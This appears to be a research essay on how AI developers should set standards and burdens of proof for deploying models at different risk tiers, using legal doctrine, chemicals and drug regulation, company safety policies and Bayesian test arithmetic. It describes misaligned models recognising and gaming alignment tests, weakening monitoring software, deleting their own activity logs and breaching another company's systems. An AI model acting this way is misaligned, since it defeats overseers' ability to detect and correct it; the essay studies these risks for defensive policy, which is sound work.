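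Navaie also thinks researchers should examine every alignment claim as though it were false. Taken literally, this would leave little room for tiers, since a chat assistant without tools would get the same scrutiny as an AI research director.

A threshold derived from the consequences of error depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so it can differ from one set in proportion to severity. In aviation the difference usually doesn't matter. A flight is worth about the same whether engineers are certifying the flight controls or the reading lights, so the worse failure also has the higher ratio. With AI, the benefits may grow along with the dangers, so a developer has to check the ratio as well as the severity.

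### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Regulators in safety-critical industries often set risk thresholds, while AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires more safeguards or more evidence. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, usually probability combined with severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, which has two risk thresholds. A risk of death to a member of the public above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

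A risk threshold could determine the evidence of alignment that a developer needs. Suppose the developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from its coding agent, and assumes that a misaligned agent would attempt to cause one. Its safeguards would miss 10% of attempts, and the current model would succeed in 1% of those missed. If p is the probability that the model is aligned, the risk is (1 − p) × 0.1 × 0.01, which stays within the limit as long as p is at least 0.9. If the next model would succeed in 50% of missed attempts, p would have to be at least 0.998.

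Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle. A company that sets one has to state how much harm it will accept, ideally before it has a model it badly wants to release, and can still choose the safety measures that work best. But every number in the calculation above except the limit is a guess. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI highly unreliable and warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

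Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become its capability threshold. Testers would then measure each new model's capabilities and wouldn't need to estimate the risk again. Even so, the researchers wanted the risk limit to inform the capability threshold without determining it.

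This advice assumed that capabilities are easier to measure than risk, which is less true now than it was in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the same problem at Anthropic, whose best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure how capable they are.

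Anthropic now also publishes regular assessments of its overall risk, in words such as "low" and "very low". This is closer to using risk estimates directly, although the estimates don't seem to have become much more reliable. Developers may have to rely on them more because capability tests are getting worse. Verbal ratings are vague, so two people can agree that a risk is "low" while their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

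### How company policies grade the stakes

A company can respond to a higher tier by strengthening its safeguards, asking for stronger evidence, or both. Safeguards limit what a misaligned model could do, while evidence helps the company judge whether the model is misaligned and whether the safeguards work. Most policies are more definite about safeguards than about evidence.

Anthropic's policy originally had an if-then structure. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company had to have certain safeguards in place, and it said it would otherwise pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* abandoned this structure in February 2026. The company now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It also argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one stopped alone, the least careful companies might set the pace of development.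 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give another reason: Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says the policy's old structure had a problem with ambiguous evidence, and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between low and high risk. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time.

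These are good reasons not to promise particular controls years in advance, but weaker reasons to give up a standard of proof, because a company in the grey zone still has to decide whether to deploy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that promise.

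The latest version does describe stronger evidence for higher stakes. According to Anthropic, when sabotage by a misaligned model first becomes plausible, a developer's argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Once AI can automate research, analyses should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and take seriously the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

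However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plans for the automated-research threshold include systematic alignment assessments, comprehensive logs of AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. Whether it also requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained depends on its competitors as well as on the danger. It promises to require one if it has a clear lead over them, and to match their protections if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument.

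OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to minimise the risks of any model that reaches High sufficiently before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The higher tier mainly requires safeguards earlier. A more dangerous model will presumably need better ones, but OpenAI uses the same word, "sufficiently", for both tiers and does not say that it must be more certain about a Critical model.

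Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its top tier, Critical. The company did so because of Astra's cyber abilities, and it required stronger safeguards as a result. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber abilities, so those abilities alone would not put a model in a higher tier at Anthropic.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company reviews a written safety case before external launch if a model has reached a relevant "critical capability level". For advanced levels of AI research ability, it also does so before large-scale internal deployment. The framework therefore calls for evidence about more capable models that it doesn't call for about others, but it gives no scale for how convincing the safety case must be.

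OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, starts instead with limits on capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. In an accompanying statement that Landymore quotes, Altman says the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. If the evidence of safety keeps improving, this works much like a standard of proof that rises with capability, but if the evidence stops improving, capability would have to stop increasing too.

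Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but does not say where the limit should be or who would enforce it. The company suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This would grade the model without considering how it is used, so the chat assistant and the research director would be in the same tier. Perplexity might work for limiting what companies build, but it would be a poor guide to how much evidence each deployment needs.

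### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Even a carefully defined threshold can be hard to apply, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

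Version 3.4 offers two ways to meet it. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so that rate has to be estimated.

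In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

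METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had criticized the previous report, from February, more strongly. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

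More access to data did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, says most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that progress in October was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range around that estimate at about 1.3 to 3, which is far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

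On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the assessment was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading. Including expectations also makes sense for an early warning, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, especially when the company has redacted some of the evidence for it.

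A developer can choose a standard of proof before settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the loss for a coding agent would be 1,000 times the gain, but there is a 10% chance that the agent speeds up research enough to belong with the research director, where the loss would be 100,000 times the gain. If the gain and the chance of misalignment are the same in both cases, the expected ratio is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100,000, or 10,900. The developer then needs to be about 99.991% confident of alignment, instead of 99.9%. Researchers who think a model probably hasn't crossed a threshold may therefore still have good reason to demand much stronger evidence than the lower tier requires.

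## Deciding who must prove what, and when the burden shifts

After a developer sets a standard of proof for each tier, it still has to decide whether the burden of proof should fall on itself or on those who object to a deployment.

### One test result under two presumptions

Suppose a developer runs 200 trials in which its new coding agent has a chance to weaken the software that monitors it. The agent never does so, but in 60 of the trials it writes that the situation may be a test. The evaluators disagree about how far to discount the good results. They put the probability of alignment between 0.98 and 0.9995 and say they have no good reason to pick any particular figure in that range.

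The threshold for deploying the coding agent was a 0.999 probability that it was safe. Under a presumption of safety, objectors have to show that the probability is below the threshold. They can't rule out 0.9995, so the developer deploys the agent. Under a presumption of danger, the developer has to show that the probability is above the threshold. It can't rule out 0.98, so the agent stays out of use.

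For the other two uses, the presumption makes no difference. The lowest estimate, 0.98, is well above the chat assistant's threshold of 0.909, and the highest, 0.9995, is below the research director's threshold of 0.99999. The burden of persuasion decides a case only when the range of reasonable estimates includes the threshold. If evaluators could always agree on a single figure, such cases would be about as rare as the exact ties that O'Connor thought unusual in school disputes. But the ranges for AI models are wide, and they will probably widen as models get better at recognising tests.

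Averaging the figures in the range doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluators have no agreed way of weighting them. If every figure is equally likely, the probability of alignment is about 0.99, and under the formula, the developer should wait. But a developer that wants to deploy can choose weights that favour the top of the range.

The size of the possible mistakes is a better guide to who should bear the burden. Suppose the loss is 1,000 times the gain B, so that deployment is justified only above a threshold of about 0.999. If the true probability of alignment is 0.9995, a developer that waits gives up about 0.5B, but if it is 0.98, one that deploys can expect to lose about 19B. The second mistake can be so much larger because the true probability can fall much further below the threshold than it can rise above it. With a threshold this high, presuming danger usually risks the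 smaller expected loss. A threshold near 0.5 would give no such reason to prefer either presumption.

### How courts move the burden

Courts sometimes move a burden from one side to the other in the middle of a case. The best-known American scheme comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1973. Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off, applied for a job there and was turned down. Since employers rarely admit to a discriminatory motive, the court set out three stages for proving one:

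1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer must give a legitimate reason. McDonnell Douglas pointed to Green's part in illegal protests against the company.
3. The applicant can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, for instance because the company had kept white employees who did comparable things.

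An employer that gives no reason at the second stage loses, but only the burden of production has shifted to the employer. The applicant bears the burden of persuasion throughout, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end.

Suppose a coding agent deletes part of its own activity log. An evaluator who reports this shouldn't have to prove why the agent did it before the developer has to respond. The developer might reply that the disk was full and the agent had instructions to free space. The evaluator can then repeat the task with an empty disk. If the agent deletes the log again, the explanation has failed. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly reran the Mythos 5 incident to see whether a belief that the targets were simulated could explain the attacks.

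The analogy needs two changes. An employer knows why it rejected an applicant, but a developer may not know why its model did something, so "We don't know" should fail the second stage even when it is sincere. And for a dangerous use, the developer should lose if the matter is still unclear after the third stage, whereas in an employment case the applicant would lose.

Another doctrine applies when an accident is itself evidence of fault. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in the street, who didn't know what had happened inside. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so the dealer had to show otherwise. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It generally requires a kind of accident that seldom happens without negligence, caused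 by something under the defendant's control. In most American states, it allows a jury to infer negligence but doesn't require it to. In some others, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant must rebut.

A recent AI incident fits the doctrine fairly well. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face could hardly have shown what went wrong inside OpenAI. But well-contained models do not normally break into other companies' computers, so the breach alone was a good reason to make OpenAI explain its containment.

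It is less clear that such a breach should create a presumption of misalignment. A model might attack a real system because its goals are bad, or because its developers told it to attack and gave it poor information about which systems were real. The breach is strong evidence of misalignment only if aligned models very rarely cause one.

Courts also sometimes put the burden on whoever holds the evidence. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient had his appendix removed at a California hospital and woke up with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say who had hurt him. The court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury.

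An AI developer has the weights, training records and logs, and outsiders see only what it gives them. Even an independent investigation may depend on the developer's help. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. If METR had borne the burden of proving that something was wrong, OpenAI could have made that much harder by refusing to supply the credits.

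This argument is stronger for the burden of production than for the burden of persuasion, because the developer can hand over its logs but has no record that shows whether the model is aligned. The argument also weakens as outsiders get more access. The parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* argued that the school district should bear the burden because it knew more, and O'Connor replied that the law already entitled them to see the records and get an independent evaluation. A developer that gave outside evaluators the same access as its employees could make a similar reply, though the high threshold would still be a reason for it to bear the burden of persuasion.

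### Industries that must prove safety before sale

In 1962, Congress reversed the default in American drug law. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within a set time, normally 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded by making companies wait for the FDA's approval, so a drug now stayed off the market if the agency did nothing. Congress also required substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a drug worked.

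The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, much as a developer could approve a model for particular uses. Approval doesn't fully control later use, because doctors can prescribe the drug for other conditions and customers can connect a chat assistant to tools that nobody considered during its assessment.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, divides the burden in a way that is closer to what AI would need. Before REACH took effect in 2007, companies could sell most older chemicals without testing them, and public authorities had to find out whether they were dangerous. REACH has three main procedures:

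- *Registration.* A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must supply data about it. The law's slogan for this is "no data, no market". Larger quantities require more data.
- *Authorisation.* For substances on a list of the most worrying chemicals, a company must show that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.
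- *Restriction.* For other substances, the authorities can impose limits or a ban, but they have to show that the risk is unacceptable.

Everyone who sells a substance in quantity has a burden of production, while the burden of persuasion depends on how dangerous the substance seems. A developer could divide the burdens the same way across tiers of deployment.

### Precaution and the cost of not acting

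Both laws reflect the precautionary principle, a name that covers several different ideas. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, has a weak version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, is much stronger and says that whoever proposes an activity should bear that burden.

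The usual objection to precaution is that it leaves out the harm caused by not acting. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, although other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes. The patients who would have benefited are hard to identify, so they rarely complain to the regulator. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further. He thinks a strong precautionary principle would forbid almost every option, including doing nothing, because almost every option carries some risk of serious harm. Holding back a coding agent, for example, could leave security flaws unfixed for attackers to find.

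The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the precautionary principle can't justify a precaution that it would also forbid because of the harm the precaution might do. Precautions must also be in proportion to the threat. This answers Sunstein, but it makes precaution look more like an ordinary comparison of harms.

That seems to me the right price to pay.

In the deployment formula, B includes the harm from waiting, so a developer that uses the formula has already weighed the security flaws that would go unfixed while a coding agent sat idle. The presumption of danger then applies only where the evidence does not settle the question.

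Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses the opposite default, which the libertarian writer Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Under it, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage the industry to regulate itself. Winter and Bullock accept that companies have good reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations, but point out that companies are also under pressure to move quickly and that markets handle risks to outsiders badly. In the formula, a company's own L leaves out much of the harm a misaligned model could do to other people.

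### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on AI developers by law. Regulators would choose risk categories and set a limit for each, and developers of high-risk systems would have to show that they stay within those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. Regulators would also have to specify the period each limit covers, since 1 in 100,000 per year is much stricter than 1 in 100,000 per day.

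Developers could draw on evidence about how a model behaves, how it works internally and how they trained it, as well as on their security, safety culture and plans for emergencies. One suggested test gives a developer 100 models, an unknown number of which have learned to deceive. The developer must identify the deceptive ones using only cases in which all the models behave identically, so it has to rely on tools for examining their internal reasoning.

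Critics object that this amounts to a ban. They argue that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for a large AI model, so a law that demanded one would stop all development or leave it to developers outside the law's reach. *Affirmative safety* itself gave the critics some support when it acknowledged that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that there was no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately.

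Part of the objection rests on the word "proof". A burden of proof requires evidence that meets some standard, which can be well short of certainty. The chat assistant's threshold allows a 1 in 11 chance of misalignment, which a developer might achieve with methods it already has. A requirement can also lead people to develop the evidence it calls for. Controlled drug trials were much less common before the 1962 law, which helped make them routine. For that to happen with AI, regulators would need to accept any good evidence, including evidence about training. If they insisted on a fixed set of behavioural tests, developers would work on passing those tests.

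The critics are right about the most dangerous uses, though. No existing method could show that a research director is 99.999% likely to be aligned, so a developer that has to show this cannot deploy one for now. Whether that is an objection to the requirement depends on how much harm an error would do. If a misaligned research director would do 100,000 times as much harm as an aligned one would do good, being unable to check its alignment is a good reason to wait.

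### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic acted on a presumption of danger. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that they also applied to any model the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below this threshold, so ambiguous evidence led to more protection.

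Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for requiring stricter safeguards, but it couldn't conclude the same about Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers) and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

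The decision concerned misuse rather than alignment, and the shifted burden was fairly light. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests and moderately increase its computing costs, but it could still release the model. A presumption that kept a model out of use would be a much heavier burden, and a company would be much more tempted to find reasons to reject it.

Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met its burden, and said it had ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Even so, outsiders can't check whether a model falls below ASL-4 if the level has no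 public definition.

The evidence about biological weapons stayed in Karnofsky's grey zone, partly because long studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. According to Anthropic (2026), this uncertainty was enough to trigger the company's own safeguards, but it made a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, because they were waiting for evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic and these outsiders had much the same evidence but started from different presumptions.

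### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly given AI developers a burden of production. Companies must document how they assess catastrophic risks and report what they find, but they don't have to persuade a regulator before deploying a model.

| Law or code | What developers must provide | To whom | Is deployment conditional on proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and reports of serious incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
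| California's SB 813 | Nothing: outside audits are voluntary | – | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The public and a state office | No |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, and a report on each covered model before it goes on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | Partly: the developer must itself judge the risks acceptable |

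California's *SB 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. These companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than the day they release a model. For models used internally, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them. A company could therefore use an AI internally as a coding agent or research director for weeks before telling anyone outside about the risk.

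SB 53 also requires these companies to comply with their own published frameworks. If a company's framework rules out deploying a certain kind of model without strong evidence of alignment, doing so breaks the law. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this group.

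*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026, sets up a system for recognising independent organisations that assess AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to undergo an audit to deploy a model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Starting in 2029, a companion law will bar unregistered auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that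 a software industry association opposed both bills for creating a separate Californian regime, while OpenAI supported them.

Two American bills would have gone further by prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. New York dropped the prohibition when it amended the act to resemble SB 53. Under both bills, the state would still have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable.

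The EU code comes closest to setting a condition. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. But signing is voluntary, the companies choose the criteria, and they don't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It needs to hear about problems first, though, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that a narrow reading of the Act's definition of an incident could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty.

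### Proposals to let governments block a model

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had favoured transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because stricter laws might have missed the real risks. He now wants stricter rules, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out his proposals of November 2026. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test the models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

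If the government can block a model only when the risk is unacceptable, deployment apparently doesn't require proof of safety, and a model with ambiguous test results goes ahead. *Affirmative safety* could use the same limit on risk and stop that model, because the developer would have to show that the model was within the limit.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is more detailed and makes the division clearer. In one version, an agency could act if a developer had failed to complete the required assessments, if the outside evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own view of the risk. The agency could therefore act against a developer that produced no evidence, but not against one whose evidence was inconclusive. That seems reasonable for a chat assistant but much too lenient for an AI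 that directs research.

Amodei also argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but adds that liability alone is not enough. In most lawsuits the injured person has to prove fault, and can do so only after the harm has happened.

### A presumption for each tier

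A developer can assign the burden of proof within the company without waiting for legislation. The scheme below combines REACH's division of burdens with the three stages from employment law.

| Tier | Starting presumption | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a chat assistant without tools | Aligned enough, once the developer has produced a standard set of test results | A serious harmful act in real use, evidence that the model deliberately misled its testers, or new tools or access |
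| High, such as a coding agent with an employee's access | Not aligned enough | Reviewers outside the product team accept the developer's evidence for this model and this level of access |
| Highest, such as a director of AI research | Not aligned enough | Reviewers outside the company accept the evidence for one named project and a fixed period |

In the upper two tiers, the original presumption should return after a serious unexplained incident or major retraining, or if someone finds that the model can evade its monitors. Approval for the highest tier should also lapse at the end of the period, so the developer has to make its case again with current evidence.

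Suppose reviewers have approved a coding agent, and a month later it deletes part of its log. The evaluator only has to show that this happened. The developer then has a fixed time, perhaps a week, to explain it, and the evaluator tests the explanation. If the cause was a full disk, the approval stands. If the cause is still unclear at the end of the week, the approval lapses, and the developer has to persuade the reviewers again.

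Before testing the model, the developer should list the events that would reverse the presumption, for the same reason it should fix its thresholds early. The list should be fairly narrow. If every odd remark in a model's reasoning reversed the presumption, staff would spend their time answering false alarms and soon learn to dismiss them. For example, a remark that a situation might be a test is a reason to give that test less weight, but it shouldn't reverse the presumption.

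When the developer doesn't know which tier a deployment belongs in, it can do what Anthropic did in 2025 and apply the higher tier until it has shown that the lower one is enough. If the higher tier would be very expensive, the developer can set the threshold from the expected ratio of loss to gain and still bear the burden of meeting it.

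## Weighing ambiguous evidence of alignment

Reviewers have to decide how much each test result should change their estimate of the probability that a model is aligned. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

### Updating on a test result

Suppose that before testing a coding agent, reviewers think there is a 5% chance that it is misaligned (their prior). An aligned agent would pass the test 99% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time. Out of 10,000 such agents, we would expect 9,500 to be aligned and 9,405 of those to pass. We would also expect 100 of the 500 misaligned agents to pass. So if the agent passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls to 100 in 9,505, or about 1.1%.

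If misaligned models usually recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, 450 of them would pass. The probability of misalignment after a pass would then be 450 in 9,855, or about 4.6%. The reviewers would see the same result as before but learn almost nothing from it.

The arithmetic is shorter with odds. A 5% chance of misalignment means the odds of alignment are 19 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The ratio is 0.99/0.20, or 4.95, for the first test and 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, for the second. The odds of alignment rise to about 94 to 1 after the first test and about 21 to 1 after the second.

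Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows how to combine this with the costs of error. For decisions that permit future conduct, he compares the likelihood ratio with the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake. Applied to deployment, his rule is to deploy when

likelihood ratio > (prior odds of misalignment) × (L/B)

For the coding agent, the right-hand side is 1/19 × 1,000, or about 53. This expresses the 0.999 threshold, which we derived earlier from how bad each kind of error would be, in terms of how strong the evidence must be. Three passes on the first test would be enough if they were independent, because 4.95 × 4.95 × 4.95 is about 121. The second test would require 42 independent passes.

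About a third of aligned models would fail at least one of those 42 tests, since an aligned model fails each one 1% of the time. A misaligned model fails each one 10% of the time, so each failure counts 10 to 1 in favour of misalignment and cancels about 24 passes. A developer that reruns a failed test and reports only the eventual pass is therefore hiding its most informative result.

Deploying the chat assistant requires a ratio of only about 0.53, so with this prior the developer could deploy it even after a completely uninformative test. In Kaplow's medical example of the same situation, a treatment is so valuable to patients who need it, and has so little downside for those who don't, that a doctor should give it after a test that reveals nothing. Deploying the research director requires a ratio of about 5,300, or six independent passes on the first test or 90 on the second.

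Nobody knows whether 5% is the right prior. On the weaker test, the coding agent would need 25 passes if the reviewers started at 1% and 58 if they started at 20%. On the better test, it would need only two passes at 1% and four at 20%. Improving the test matters more here than agreeing on the prior. Evaluators can also report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to their own priors.

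### Tests with a shared blind spot

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that a misaligned model that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. Alignment tests often are not independent. If all 42 take place in the same simulated office, with the same implausible email addresses, a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the others.

Suppose half of all misaligned models recognise this style of test and then behave exactly as an aligned model would. The first few tests catch nearly all of the other half. The remaining misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones do, so further passes provide no more evidence of alignment. The combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, and the probability of misalignment never falls below about 2.6%.

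More generally, if a misaligned model has probability r of seeing through the whole set of tests, the combined ratio can't exceed 1/r. To reach 53, the developer has to be about 98% sure that a misaligned model would not see through the whole set.

Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 programs written to one specification on a million inputs, and found that different programs failed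 on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Alignment evaluators who use the same simulation software, or have the same AI model write their scenarios, will probably also make some of the same mistakes.

### How much failure-free testing can show

A developer might instead try to test a model so many times that any serious fault would have appeared. If the model misbehaves with probability f in each trial, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so n clean trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

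The 200 clean trials of the coding agent described earlier therefore show only that it weakens its monitoring software less than about 1.5% of the time. If copies of the agent had 10,000 opportunities a day, they could still weaken the software about 150 times a day. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

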